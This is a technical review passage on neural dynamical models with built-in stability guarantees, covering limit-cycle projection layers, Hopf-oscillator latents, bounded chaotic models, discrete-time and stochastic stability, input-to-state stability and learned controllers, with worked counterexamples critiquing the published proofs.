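The shape of a real system's cycle is rarely known in advance. The model therefore uses a simple shape in a transformed space, and learns the transformation along with the dynamics:

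1. An invertible network φ turns the state x into a latent state z = φ(x).
2. A nominal model h proposes a latent velocity h(z).
3. Outside S, a stability correction checks whether b = ∇V·h + αV is negative. If it is not, the layer subtracts (b + η)∇V/|∇V|², where η ≥ 0 is an optional slack term that another network can supply.
4. On S, an invariance correction acts on the result. If S is a surface C(z) = 0, it removes the velocity component along ∇C, so that C stays at zero. If S is a solid region C(z) ≥ 0, it acts on the boundary and makes the velocity point inwards.
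5. The model maps the corrected velocity back to the original space.

This example uses the unit circle, with C = |z|² − 1, constant q and ε = 1. The point on the circle nearest to z is z/|z|, so V = (|z| − 1)². The table shows the corrections applied to a nominal model with constant velocity (1, 1), using α = 1 and no slack.

| State | V | Correction | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | none | (1, 1) |
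| (1, 0) | 0 | invariance, subtracts (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (2, 0) | 1 | stability, subtracts (1.5, 0) | (−0.5, 1) |

The state moves towards the circle from inside and outside. A state on the circle moves along it but does not keep going round. Its angle θ changes at the rate cos θ − sin θ, which is zero at 45° and 225°, and all other points on the circle move towards the equilibrium at 45°. The construction guarantees a stable invariant circle but not periodic motion, so whether the model circulates depends on what h learns from the data. Similarly, for a line of equilibria, the corrections make the line attracting but do not constrain the velocity along it.

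### The four experiments

Takeishi and Kawahara first tested their model on the system dr/dt = r(1 − r²), dθ/dt = 1 in polar coordinates, whose limit cycle is the unit circle. This is the same system that served as a counterexample to Griss Salas and King's convergence claim. They trained on four short trajectories, each covering less than a quarter of a turn. The model was given the exact circle as S and needed no map φ. Over 20 test trajectories, its average error was consistently lower than that of the same network without the corrections. They note that convergence to the right cycle is unsurprising because it is built into the model.

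The next system was

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₂), dx₂/dt = x₁².

Every state on the line x₁ = 0 is an equilibrium, and every other trajectory converges to a point on it. The model learned the direction of the line, and the learned V decreased towards it. Only the equilibria with x₂ > 1 are stable, although Takeishi and Kawahara describe the equilibria as stable without this qualification. The quantity x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² is constant along trajectories, so each trajectory off the line follows a half circle from the part of the line below x₂ = 1 to the part above it. For example, a state that starts at (0.01, −2) is 3 units away from the line about 2.1 time units later.

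The line therefore attracts without being stable, and no V of the required form can decrease along all these paths, because V is close to zero at the start of such a path and at least 9ε at its farthest point. The model cannot reproduce this system, however long it is trained. The experiment did not reveal this because it covered only the contours of V and included no test predictions.

The third system was the Van der Pol oscillator with μ = 2. It was run forwards in time, unlike in Harting and colleagues' experiments, so it has an attracting limit cycle, for which no formula is known. The training data were velocities on a 20 × 20 grid of states, and φ had to learn to bend a circle into the cycle. The learned field resembled the true one even outside the grid, and errors over 400-step runs were well below those of the model without a guarantee. Without φ, the learned V could not match the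 cycle's shape.

The last test used a simulated flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices alternately from its two sides. Each snapshot records the local rotation of the fluid at 89,351 grid points. Takeishi and Kawahara compressed each snapshot to 26 coordinates by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and lost 0.1% of the energy. They trained the model on 600 snapshots from the period when the vortices were still growing, then used it to predict the fully developed oscillation.

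Their model oscillated plausibly, with a slight phase error, while the unconstrained network and a model with one stable equilibrium both failed to reproduce the cycle. The equilibrium model was bound to fail, so the comparison with the unconstrained network is more informative, but it consists of pictures of the flow with no error measure. The guarantee also applies only to the 26 coordinates, not to the flow itself.

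### Gaps in the stability proof

The theorem allows both α and the slack η to be zero, in which case V can stay constant along a trajectory even with the stability correction. If h only rotates the plane, every circle around the centre is invariant, and no trajectory that starts away from the centre converges.

A positive slack makes V strictly decrease at every state outside S where its gradient exists, but trajectories can still fail to converge to S. Suppose that outside the unit circle h gives dr/dt = −(r − 2)², with α = 0 and η > 0. At r = 2 the correction is active and pushes the state inwards. For r > 2 the nominal velocity already lowers V, so the layer does not change it. The trajectory from r = 3 is then r = 2 + 1/(1 + t), which approaches the circle r = 2 without ever reaching it. LaSalle's principle does not apply here because the correction switches on abruptly at r = 2, making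 the vector field discontinuous.

A positive α removes the problem and makes LaSalle's principle unnecessary. The condition dV/dt ≤ −αV gives

distance to S ≤ √(V(z(0))/ε) e^(−αt/2)

for as long as the solution exists. Takeishi and Kawahara instead cite LaSalle's principle for asymptotic stability, although by itself it gives only attraction. For a bounded S, stability follows because V is continuous near S, zero on it and positive elsewhere. They used α = 0.01 in all their experiments.

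If S is unbounded, a solution may go to infinity in finite time, before it converges to S. Suppose S is the line z₁ = 0 and h gives dz₁/dt = −z₁ and dz₂/dt = z₂². With V = z₁² and α = 0.01, neither correction changes these dynamics. Starting from (1, 1), z₂ goes to infinity as t approaches 1, while z₁ has only fallen to about 0.37.

Takeishi and Kawahara describe a cycle in many dimensions by z₁² + z₂² = r² and ignore the other coordinates, arguing that φ can learn which directions matter. In three or more dimensions, this equation describes an unbounded cylinder. In the fluid model, two latent coordinates therefore approach a circle, but the other 24 are unconstrained and can diverge. Guaranteeing a cycle would also require a condition that brings those 24 to zero.

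Mapping the velocity back is another weak point. By the chain rule, dz/dt = J(x) dx/dt, where J is the Jacobian of φ, so the last step should be

dx/dt = J(x)⁻¹f̃(φ(x)),

where f̃ is the corrected latent velocity. The printed formula is φ⁻¹(f̃(φ(x))), which treats a velocity as if it were a position. For φ(x) = x + 1 and f̃(z) = −z, the latent equilibrium z = 0 corresponds to x = −1, and the correct formula gives dx/dt = −(x + 1). The printed one gives dx/dt = −x − 2, which settles at −2. The two agree when φ is linear, so the experiments without φ are unaffected. If the code follows the printed formula, the theorem does not cover the Van der Pol and fluid models.

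Those two models also use an augmented network for φ, which adds extra coordinates before transforming the state. Takeishi and Kawahara chose it because it can represent maps that are not continuous deformations. They report that the version without extra coordinates was also sufficient, and that version would have been safer because the theorem requires φ to be invertible between spaces of the same dimension.

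Without the invariance correction, h may point out of S at some states, and no ordinary solution starts from those states. Boetius and colleagues found the same defect at a single target. The correction supplies a velocity that lets the solution continue. Its stated purpose is to keep trajectories from escaping S, but no trajectory can escape if α is positive, because V would have to rise from zero at states where it must fall.

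A computed state almost never satisfies C(z) = 0 exactly, so the code applies the correction wherever |C| is below a small tolerance. Inside this band the velocity has no component along ∇C, so C stops changing. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the unit circle, a trajectory from outside stops approaching at r = 1.005 and one from inside at r = 0.995. The error is small, but the implemented model has a continuum of invariant circles in the band instead of one attracting cycle, so the theorem no longer applies to it.

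### Why a cycle cannot attract every state

The centre of the unit circle is equally far from every point on the circle, so V has no gradient there. V = (|z| − 1)² has a sharp peak at the centre, and if q is not constant, V can jump there. The decrease condition requires an outward speed of at least α(1 − r)/2 at distance r from the centre. Just beside the centre, the velocity must therefore point away from it on every side with a speed of at least about α/2, which is impossible for a continuous vector field.

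The true system satisfies dV/dt = −2r(1 + r)V, so the relative rate at which V decreases falls to zero at the centre. With α = 0.01, the condition alters the true velocity only within 0.005 of the centre, whereas α = 1 would extend that distance to 0.37.

No choice of V can show that a limit cycle attracts every trajectory in the plane, because a closed orbit in the plane always encloses an equilibrium, and a trajectory that starts at that equilibrium stays there. *Singularity-free Guiding Vector Field for Robot Navigation* (2020) proves more generally that an asymptotically stable limit cycle cannot attract all of n-dimensional space.

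We can see why some states do not converge to the cycle by stretching a disc across it, like a soap film on a wire loop, and letting each point of the disc follow its trajectory. If every state converged to the cycle, the whole disc would lie inside a thin tube around the cycle after some finite time, and its edge would still run once around the cycle. But a loop that goes once around a thin tube cannot be the edge of a disc inside the tube, because the disc would have to cross the hole in the middle. So some point of the original disc does not converge to the cycle. In three or more dimensions, there must be infinitely many such points, because a disc could go around any finite number of them.

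*On topological properties of compact attractors on Hausdorff spaces* (2023) treats such restrictions for general attractors. For example, no point on a circle can be globally asymptotically stable. The flow dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ from the section on LaSalle's principle sends every state on the circle to one equilibrium, which is possible only because that equilibrium is not stable.

A smooth V that allows for the exceptional state works better. *Universal Construction of Generalized Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies the same unit-circle system and gives the exact potential ¼(r² − 1)² − ¼. Its derivative along trajectories is −r²(r² − 1)², which is zero on the circle and at the centre, so by LaSalle's principle every trajectory approaches one or the other. The radius never falls below the smaller of its starting value and 1, so every trajectory that starts away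 from the centre approaches the circle.

The paper trained a network to find this function from the equations, without giving it the circle as a target. The network's derivative was nearly zero at the centre and around the circle, and negative elsewhere.

A possible repair for the projection layer is to require dV/dt ≤ −α|z|²V instead of dV/dt ≤ −αV, where V = ¼(|z|² − 1)² is the potential. The required speed towards the circle is then ¼α|z|·||z|² − 1|, which goes to zero at the centre. The true system satisfies this condition with equality when α = 4. The nominal velocity should also be zero at the centre and tangent to the circle at every point on it, so that the correction doesn't jump.

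### Learned cycles from a fixed oscillator

Another way to obtain a cycle is to fix the latent dynamics and learn only the map. Stölzle, Rusch and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Move in Rhythm*, do this for robots that repeat a motion, such as wiping or swimming. Their latent system is a Hopf oscillator, a standard model of how a stable cycle grows around an unstable equilibrium:

dr/dt = α(1 − r²/R²)r, dθ/dt = ω(θ), dyᵢ/dt = −βyᵢ for i > 2.

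Here r and θ are polar coordinates for the first two latent variables, and R is the radius of the cycle. A network with positive output gives the angular velocity ω, so the state cannot stop on the cycle. The other latent variables decay to zero, so the attracting set is a bounded cycle rather than a cylinder. The model maps latent velocities back to the original coordinates with the inverse Jacobian.

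Stölzle and colleagues prove that every trajectory with r > 0 converges to the cycle exponentially. The exceptional set r = 0 is a point in the plane and a line in three dimensions, as the disc argument requires. Convergence is still slow near r = 0, contrary to their conclusion that exponential convergence prevents slow stretches where the robot might stall. With α = R = 1, a trajectory that starts at r = 0.01 takes about 5.3 time units to reach r = 0.9, and each tenfold reduction in the starting radius adds another 2.3.

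They compared the model with ordinary and recurrent networks, neural differential equations, diffusion policies (which generate a stretch of motion by gradually removing noise) and two earlier methods with built-in cycles. The model did best on most types of data and most measures. Its cycle matched the demonstrated shape about five times more closely than the cycle from one of the earlier methods.

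Diffusion policies imitated a set of handwritten letters more accurately, probably because each policy had to cover several widely separated drawings of the same letter. An ordinary network was slightly better on complicated outlines when it started near the demonstration, but much worse when it started farther away. One would expect this if the guarantee matters mainly away from the data.

On a robot arm, the largest deviation from the target shapes was between 3 and 14 millimetres. The arm also learned to wipe a whiteboard and succeeded in every trial. A turtle-like robot needed one oscillator for each front flipper, and a controller adjusted their speeds to keep them in step. The flippers started out of phase, came within one degree of each other in 4.72 seconds, and then stayed within 0.2 degrees on average.

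The model cannot represent a path that crosses itself, such as a figure of eight, because it assigns one velocity to each position. Stölzle and colleagues suggest adding velocity or progress along the path to the state. The model can represent sharp corners, but they require φ to distort space strongly, which can make nearby trajectories separate markedly before they converge. A robot might exceed its joint limits along the way, even though the proof of convergence still holds.

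Other recent work finds cycles without guaranteeing them in advance. *Recurrent neural chemical reaction networks trained to switch dynamical behaviours* (2026) describes a simulated chemical system trained on data generated from 630 points of a circle. The trained system had a stable cycle close to the circle, with an unstable equilibrium inside. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that the internal states of trained recurrent controllers settle into closed loops and return to them after a disturbance, although nothing in the architecture requires it. These observations of particular trained networks don't rule out divergence from an untested state.

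The Hopf oscillator can also help analyse data. *Data-driven inference of Hopf normal form representations from oscillatory time series* (2026) infers coordinates in which noisy oscillations follow the oscillator's equations, without knowing the equations of the system that produced them. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) learns a smooth invertible map between a given system and a template. With a two-dimensional cycle as the template, the method located a cycle hidden in an 18-dimensional system. That cycle attracts nearby trajectories in some directions and repels them in others, so an ordinary simulation would not have settled on it.

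### Bounded models of chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially, so no model can predict the exact state far ahead. A model can still reproduce long-run statistics, such as how often the state visits each region, if its trajectories stay bounded. Many chaotic systems are dissipative, meaning all their trajectories enter a bounded region and stay there. *Learning Dissipative Chaotic Dynamics with Boundedness Guarantee* (Tang, Sapsis and Azizan, 2024) builds this property into a learned model.

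They learn a quadratic energy V(x) = (x − x₀)′Q(x − x₀), with Q positive definite, and a level c > 0. The model has to satisfy

dV/dt ≤ c − V.

The layer that enforces this has the same form as Manek and Kolter's:

f = f̂ − ∇V · ReLU(∇V·f̂ + V − c)/|∇V|².

The argument that proved exponential stability in the first section, applied to V − c instead of V, gives

V(x(t)) ≤ c + (V(x(0)) − c)e^(−t).

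A trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid V ≤ c therefore never leaves it, and one that starts outside approaches it. V never exceeds the larger of V(x(0)) and c. Inside the ellipsoid, V may rise and fall, which allows chaotic motion.

The positive level c also avoids the division by zero that occurs when the target is a single point. At the centre x₀, both V and ∇V are zero, so the argument of the ReLU is −c. The correction is therefore zero in a neighbourhood of x₀, where f equals f̂. The corrected field f is locally Lipschitz everywhere if f̂ is.

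The five-variable Lorenz 96 system, a simple model of waves in the atmosphere, shows that a true chaotic system can meet this condition. Its equations are

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂)xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + 8,

with the indices arranged in a ring. For V = |x|², the products of three variables cancel in the sum, which leaves

dV/dt + V = −|x|² + 16Σxᵢ = 320 − Σ(xᵢ − 8)² ≤ 320.

So c = 320 works, and all trajectories approach a ball of radius 17.9. As in the single-equilibrium case, a layer with this V and c cannot increase the velocity error at any state. The better-known Lorenz 63 system also meets the condition, with V = |x − (0, 0, 38)|² and c = 2,370.

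The condition fixes the decay rate at 1 in the chosen units of time, so one has to rescale time first for a system that dissipates more slowly.

The prediction loss alone does not single out one ellipsoid, because any larger level of V would also give a valid bound for the true system in the Lorenz examples. Tang, Sapsis and Azizan therefore add a penalty proportional to the ellipsoid's volume. They describe the learned ellipsoid as an outer estimate of the true system's attractor, the set on which its long-run motion takes place, but the theorem proves this only for the model's attractor. Too strong a penalty could shrink the ellipsoid until it cuts off part of the true attractor, and the layer would then distort correct velocities. In the published plots for all three test systems, the true trajectories end up inside the learned ellipsoid.

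The test systems were Lorenz 63, Lorenz 96 and a 32-variable approximation of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts. The training data for Lorenz 96 were only four trajectories of 500 steps each. Without the layer, the same network diverged after about 50 time units on Lorenz 96 and shortly after 125 on the flame equation. With the layer, the flame model's predictions gradually drifted away from the exact state but stayed within the ellipsoid.

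Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, carry the idea over to models that predict a whole spatial field one time step ahead. The condition becomes

V(next state) ≤ α max(V(current state), c), with 0 < α < 1.

If V starts above c, it shrinks by at least the factor α per step until it reaches c, and after that it cannot exceed c. A smooth switch between the original and corrected predictions loosens the bound slightly. With the switch steepness used in the paper, the proof holds for any α below 0.9913, and the experiments used 0.99.

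The correction in ECO is not a nearest-point projection. Let ŵ be a prediction that violates the limit V ≤ b, let w₀ be the centre of the ellipsoid, and write Q = LL′. The layer moves ŵ towards

w₀ + √b (L′)⁻¹(ŵ − w₀)/|ŵ − w₀|.

This point lies on the boundary, but it can be far from ŵ even when the violation is tiny. For w₀ = 0, b = 1 and Q with diagonal entries 1 and 4, the state (0.447, 0.447) is already on the boundary, but the formula moves it to (0.707, 0.354). The layer can therefore make an accurate prediction worse. Multiplying ŵ − w₀ by √(b/V(ŵ)) would avoid the jump and is just as easy to compute.

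Both papers project the states onto the two directions of greatest variation and compare their long-run distribution with the true one. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The last three rows are from ECO, with a Fourier neural operator (a network that processes fields through their frequencies) as the underlying model. The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluid flow, which is more turbulent at a higher Reynolds number.

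| System | Unconstrained | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz 96, 5 variables | 9.79 | 0.41 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 32 variables | 3.06 | 0.84 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 512 grid points | 14.83 | 1.00 |
| Navier–Stokes, Reynolds number 40 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Navier–Stokes, Reynolds number 500 | 14.25 | 0.33 |

The gaps are large mostly because the unconstrained models diverge, and a trajectory that has left the attractor has no useful statistics. In the fourth row, where the unconstrained model's errors were already small, the constraint helped much less, and the constrained model was slightly worse on another measure of the distribution, at 0.044 against 0.042. Neither paper compares its layer with other ways of preventing divergence, such as penalties that encourage dissipation during training.

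Boundedness alone is also weak evidence of accuracy. The field f(x) = x₀ − x satisfies the constraint for every Q and c, but all its trajectories converge to x₀. The realistic statistics in these experiments come from fitting the data, and the constraint keeps the trajectories in the region where that fit is useful.

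## Discrete time steps, noise and external inputs

For dx/dt = −x, the function V = x² decreases along every trajectory. Euler's method with step length h replaces x by (1 − h)x, so a step of length 2.5 multiplies x by −1.5. After ten such steps, a simulation that starts at x = 1 reaches about 58. The model is stable, but the proof of its stability covers only exact solutions, so it does not rule out a diverging simulation.

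### A safe step size

A bound on the curvature of V gives a step length that is short enough. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian of V exceeds K, a Taylor expansion gives

V(x + hf) ≤ V(x) + h∇V·f + ½Kh²|f|².

The middle term is negative and the last is positive, so V falls as long as

h < −2∇V·f/(K|f|²).

For dx/dt = −x and V = x², K is 2 and the limit is h < 2, which matches Euler's method, since it diverges when h exceeds 2. In the projection layer's worked example, V = |x|² and the corrected velocity at (1, 0) was (−0.5, 1). This gives ∇V·f = −1 and |f|² = 1.25, so the limit is h < 0.8. After one step V equals 1 − h + 1.25h², so it falls from 1 to 0.8 for h = 0.4 but rises to 1.25 for h = 1.

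If dV/dt ≤ −αV, V ≥ c₁|x|² and |f| ≤ L|x| also hold, any step length h below 2αc₁/(KL²) is safe for all states. This limit can be very small for a fast oscillation with little damping. For example, if the state circles the origin at 10 radians per time unit while V = |x|² decays at the rate 0.01, the limit is about 0.0001, which means more than 6,000 Euler steps per turn.

Better solvers relax the limit but don't always remove it. The standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method diverges on dx/dt = −x for steps above about 2.79. The implicit Euler method uses the velocity at the end of the step, so x_{k+1} = x_k + hf(x_{k+1}). If V is convex,

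V(x_k) ≥ V(x_{k+1}) − h∇V(x_{k+1})·f(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 + αh)V(x_{k+1}),

so V falls for every step length. The price is solving an equation for x_{k+1} at each step.

### Scaling the predicted next state

The alternative is to learn the step itself. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics*, model the map from one state to the next and require

V(x_{k+1}) ≤ βV(x_k), with 0 < β < 1.

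If V(x_{k+1}) ≤ βV(x_k) and V lies between c₁|x|² and c₂|x|², then |x_k| ≤ √(c₂/c₁) β^(k/2)|x₀|. The decrease condition doesn't involve ∇V, but the next states that satisfy it form a region with a curved boundary rather than a half-space, so finding the one nearest to the prediction f̂(x) generally requires an optimiser. Lawrence and colleagues instead shrink f̂(x) towards the origin.

For a convex V with V(0) = 0, V(γy) ≤ γV(y) whenever γ is between 0 and 1. So if a prediction y = f̂(x) breaks the limit, multiplying it by

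γ = βV(x)/V(y)

is enough. For a non-convex V, they solve V(γy) = βV(x) for γ. The left side is too small at γ = 0 and too large at γ = 1, so bisection always finds a solution, and they speed it up with Newton's method. The gradient for training comes from differentiating the equation at its solution, so it doesn't depend on how the solver got there.

This construction handles the target better than the continuous-time projection, which can make the velocity discontinuous there. As x approaches the origin, the upper limit βV(x) approaches zero, which forces the next state to zero whatever f̂(0) is. The guarantee also holds when V has false minima, because a discrete step can jump over the surrounding ridge. But if the data are closely spaced samples of a continuous motion, the true state makes no such jump, and the model will be wrong near those minima.

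Lawrence and colleagues also prove that the root-finding model is continuous if V increases along every ray from the origin. They consider this condition easy to satisfy with their networks, but one of these is the squared-norm design, which can have a false minimum, as shown in an earlier section. When it does, V falls along part of a ray, so the equation for γ can have several solutions and the chosen one can jump, although the model still converges.

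Scaling can also make a good prediction worse. Suppose V = x₁² + 100x₂², the limit βV(x) is 1, the true next state is (1, 0) and the prediction is (1, 0.1). The prediction has V = 2, so it must be scaled toward the origin to meet the limit. This reduces x₁ from its correct value of 1 to at most 0.71 and raises the prediction error from 0.1 to at least 0.3.

| Correction | Next state | V | Distance from true state |
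|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.1) | 2 | 0.10 |
| Convex formula | (0.5, 0.05) | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Root-finding | (0.71, 0.07) | 1 | 0.30 |

The convex formula overshoots the limit, and for a quadratic V it overshoots more the worse the violation is.

One of the original experiments used a two-variable system with a saturating control term, sampled every 0.1 time units. From new starting states, the root-finding model with a non-convex V followed the true path more closely than two models with convex V. Those two models also used the convex formula, so the comparison doesn't show whether the shape of V or the overshoot caused their larger errors.

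### Random dynamics

With noise, V can rise on some steps, so the usual condition concerns its average:

E[V(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ βV(x_t).

If V also has the two quadratic bounds, the state converges to the origin exponentially with probability one. Applying the condition t times gives E[V(x_t)] ≤ β^t V(x₀). For any δ between β and 1, Markov's inequality then shows that V(x_t) exceeds δ^t with probability at most (β/δ)^t V(x₀). These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one, V(x_t) exceeds δ^t only finitely often.

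The choice of V matters here too. In the system x_{t+1} = 1.2ω_t x_t, where each ω_t is an independent standard normal variable, the expected value of x² grows by 44% per step, but that of |x| shrinks by about 4%. The same argument with V = |x| shows that almost every trajectory converges to zero, although the expected value of x² goes to infinity.

Lawrence and colleagues use a mixture density network, which outputs the weights, means and covariances of several Gaussian distributions for the next state. The average of a general V over such a mixture has no convenient formula, so they constrain the overall mean and the spread separately. If μ_t is the mean of the prediction for step t, they scale the next mean so that

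V(μ_{t+1}) ≤ βV(μ_t),

and keep the covariance within a fixed multiple of V(μ_{t+1}). The means then converge on every path. For the states themselves, their theorem concludes only that the mean square stays small if the starting state is small. Their assumptions give more than that. The expected squared distance from the origin is at most a multiple of β^t, so the Borel–Cantelli argument proves almost sure convergence of the states as well.

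However, this limit on the next mean does not depend on where the noise has put the state. In the stable process x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t(1 + 0.1ω_t), a large positive ω_t raises the next mean. With V = x² and β = 0.99, the true process exceeds the limit on about 15% of steps, so a model that always satisfies the limit must be wrong on those steps.

In their experiment with a nonlinear stochastic system, Lawrence and colleagues trained on pairs of successive states, so the earlier mean was unavailable and they used the condition V(μ_{t+1}) ≤ βV(x_t). They warn that this may not ensure stability over a whole simulated run. For V = |x|², if the total variance is s|μ_{t+1}|², the mean square changes by a factor of at most (1 + s)β per step, so it shrinks if (1 + s)β < 1. With β = 0.99, this condition requires the standard deviation to stay below about 10% of the mean's distance from the origin.

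Both versions require the noise to shrink to zero as the state approaches the target. The process x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + ω_t never settles because its noise has a constant size. A weaker condition, E[V(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ βV(x_t) + c, suits this process and limits the expected value of V to at most c/(1 − β) in the long run. With V = x² and noise of variance 1, β is 0.81 and c is 1, so the bound is about 5.3, which equals the true long-run variance.

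### Later discrete-time models

*LILAD* (Jena, Li and Xie, 2025) applies the root-finding correction to a family of systems, such as pendulums with different lengths and damping. Given observed pairs of states and next states from a new system, a transformer predicts the next state for any other starting point without retraining. A second transformer computes V from the same examples. Training alternates between the two networks to reduce violations of the decrease condition, and at test time bisection removes the violations that remain.

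The table gives the mean absolute error over 20 trajectories, compared with a transformer trained only for prediction.

| System | Variables | Prediction only | LILAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.039 | 0.011 |
| Connected microgrids | 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Epidemic in two populations | 8 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Heat on a 10 × 10 grid | 100 | 6.354 | 0.060 |

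The errors varied widely between trajectories. For the pendulum, the standard deviation was several times the mean for both models. The last row shows the largest gain, but the temperatures there decay to zero, which gives a model that must converge to zero a large advantage over one that can diverge. As with the original pendulum tests of Manek and Kolter, this gain is little evidence of accuracy while the system is still decaying.

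Some systems combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, like a ball that falls and bounces. In *Data-Driven Stability and Optimality Certificates for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, Montenegro, Leudo and Sanfelice train neural Lyapunov functions for such systems when the equations are known. V must decrease during the continuous motion and at each jump. If the equations allow several velocities or next states, V must decrease for all of them.

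### Input-to-state stability

A model with inputs can be stable when the input is zero and still diverge under a constant nonzero input. For dx/dt = −x + xu, the origin is globally exponentially stable when u = 0, but when u = 2 any nonzero state grows like e^t.

Input-to-state stability rules this out. It requires that

|x(t)| ≤ b(|x(0)|, t) + g(sup|u|)

for every bounded input. The function b is zero when x(0) is zero, increases with |x(0)| and fades to zero over time. The function g is zero at zero and increasing. So a bounded input produces a bounded state, and the effect of the starting state dies out.

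To enforce this in a model dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)u, one can extend the projection layer with one extra term:

f = f̂ − ∇V · ReLU(∇V·f̂ + |G′∇V|²/(2γ²) + αV)/|∇V|²,

where γ > 0 limits the response to the input. The extra term covers the worst the input can do, because for any u

∇V·Gu ≤ |G′∇V|²/(2γ²) + ½γ²|u|².

Together these give dV/dt ≤ −αV + ½γ²|u|². If V lies between c₁|x|² and c₂|x|², it follows that

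|x(t)| ≤ √(c₂/c₁) |x(0)| e^(−αt/2) + γ sup|u|/√(2αc₁).

In the example, G(x) = x. With V = x² and α = γ = 1, the layer keeps the nominal velocity −x for |x| up to about 0.71 and replaces it with −½x − x³ for larger |x|. With u = 2, a state that starts above zero now settles at about 1.22, within the guaranteed bound of 1.41.

Kojima and Okamoto derived a projection of this form, with ½|y|² in place of αV, where y is the model's output. The resulting condition is the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality, and it bounds the total output:

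∫|y|²dt ≤ γ²∫|u|²dt + 2V(x(0)).

They were motivated by an unconstrained network that predicted well on its training inputs but produced unbounded outputs for new step inputs. Besides the system with two stable points described earlier, they tested the method on a glucose–insulin simulator. Their experiments used Euler's method. They also clipped each state variable at a magnitude of ten during training, so bounded states in training are not evidence for the theorem.

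Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Input-to-State Stable Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, get the property from the weights of a recurrent network instead:

dx/dt = −x/τ + Wσ(Ax + Bu + μ) + ν.

In the simplest version, the network is input-to-state stable if A has full rank and the largest eigenvalue of AW + (AW)′ is below 2/τ. When the trained A violates the eigenvalue condition, the model divides A by a number just large enough to restore it. These networks served as fast substitutes for electronic circuits in a commercial simulator. The circuits ranged from a one-transistor amplifier to a block with 1,000 to 2,000 transistors. The networks reproduced the circuits accurately, even when they were connected to components absent from the training data.

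Input-to-state stability doesn't guarantee that feedback connections are stable. The system dx/dt = −x + u is input-to-state stable, but feeding its state back as u = 2x makes it diverge. Passivity is more useful here because a negative feedback loop of two passive systems is itself passive. A system is passive if its stored energy grows no faster than u·y, the power supplied through its input and output.

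Sampling can destroy passivity, even without numerical error. Suppose a constant force pushes a resting spring for one time step. The velocity at the start of the step is zero, so force times velocity is zero, but the spring ends the step with energy. Luong and Moon (2026), in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, therefore build the energy condition into a discrete-time network, where it applies to the difference between any two trajectories. For the passive case, their condition requires the current input to affect the current output directly, which avoids the problem in the spring example.

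With 100 noisy training samples from a damped spring, the constrained model had a mean error of 0.143, compared with 0.389 for an unconstrained network. With 200 clean samples, the unconstrained network was more accurate on all three test systems. Training the constrained model on the spring took about eight minutes, compared with 6.3 hours for a continuous-time model with a similar guarantee.

Other models use parts of these methods. *Input-to-State Stable Bundle Koopman Neural ODEs for Learning Controlled Dynamics* (2026) uses a matrix inequality for input-to-state stability as a training penalty, which encourages this stability but doesn't guarantee it. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) learns an observer, which estimates the state from measurements. It projects the term that corrects the estimate and leaves the learned dynamics unchanged.

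### Learning a controller with the model

Many systems that need a controller are unstable without one, so a model that is stable by itself would be wrong. Kashima, Yoshiuchi and Kawano (2022), in *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models*, require stability only under a learned controller k(x). They assume that the effect of the input, g(x)u, is known and learn the remaining field:

f = f̂ − ∇V · ReLU(∇V·(f̂ + gk) + W)/|∇V|²,

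where W(x) is the required decrease, positive away from the origin. V then falls along dx/dt = f + gk for any weights, while f alone can stay unstable. On a Van der Pol-type oscillator, the learned f kept the limit cycle of the uncontrolled system, and the controller brought both the model and the true system to rest.

Their second theorem covers the true system wherever the model's error is less than W divided by an upper bound on |∇V|. With the first settings, this condition failed at 13 of 10,000 data points. After retuning, it held at all of them, though the new controller applied much larger inputs. Kashima and colleagues concluded that the controller was guaranteed to stabilise the true system, but that doesn't follow. Their bound on |∇V| stays positive at the origin and they chose W proportional to |x|², so the allowed error shrinks like |x|² near the origin. A trained model's error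 typically shrinks only like |x|, so it exceeds the limit close to the origin, between the data points. A bound on |∇V| proportional to |x| would avoid this problem.

Min, Richards and Azizan (2023), in *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, drop the assumption that the input's effect is known. Their method, CoILS, learns a nominal model f̂(x, u) and corrects it by

f(x, u) = f̂(x, u) − ∇V · ReLU(∇V·f̂(x, k(x)) + αV)/|∇V|².

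The correction depends on the controller's chosen input k(x), but the model subtracts it for every input u. The closed loop is exponentially stable on bounded regions if ∇V is nonzero away from the origin. Since V is not convex, ∇V can vanish elsewhere, so the implementation replaces |∇V|² in the denominator by 0.001 wherever it is smaller. The paper argues that this safeguard makes no difference once the decrease condition holds. But |∇V|² is always below 0.001 close to the origin. With V = ½x², α = 1 and a nominal closed loop dx/dt = x, the safeguarded velocity there is x(1 − 1500x²), so the origin is unstable and the state settles about 0.026 away from it.

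They tested CoILS on a Van der Pol oscillator, an inverted pendulum and a bicycle following a circular path, with 100,000 samples for each. In the plotted runs, the controller stabilised both the model and the true system. On the pendulum, the model and the true system approached the target at quite different speeds because of model errors near zero velocity. With their equation and parameters, the oscillator's origin is unstable without control, although they describe it as already stable, so this test was harder than they suggest.

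*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) designs the controller on a compressed, learned model. If V falls by a factor ρ per step in that model, the true system satisfies

V(next state) ≤ ρV(current state) + Lε,

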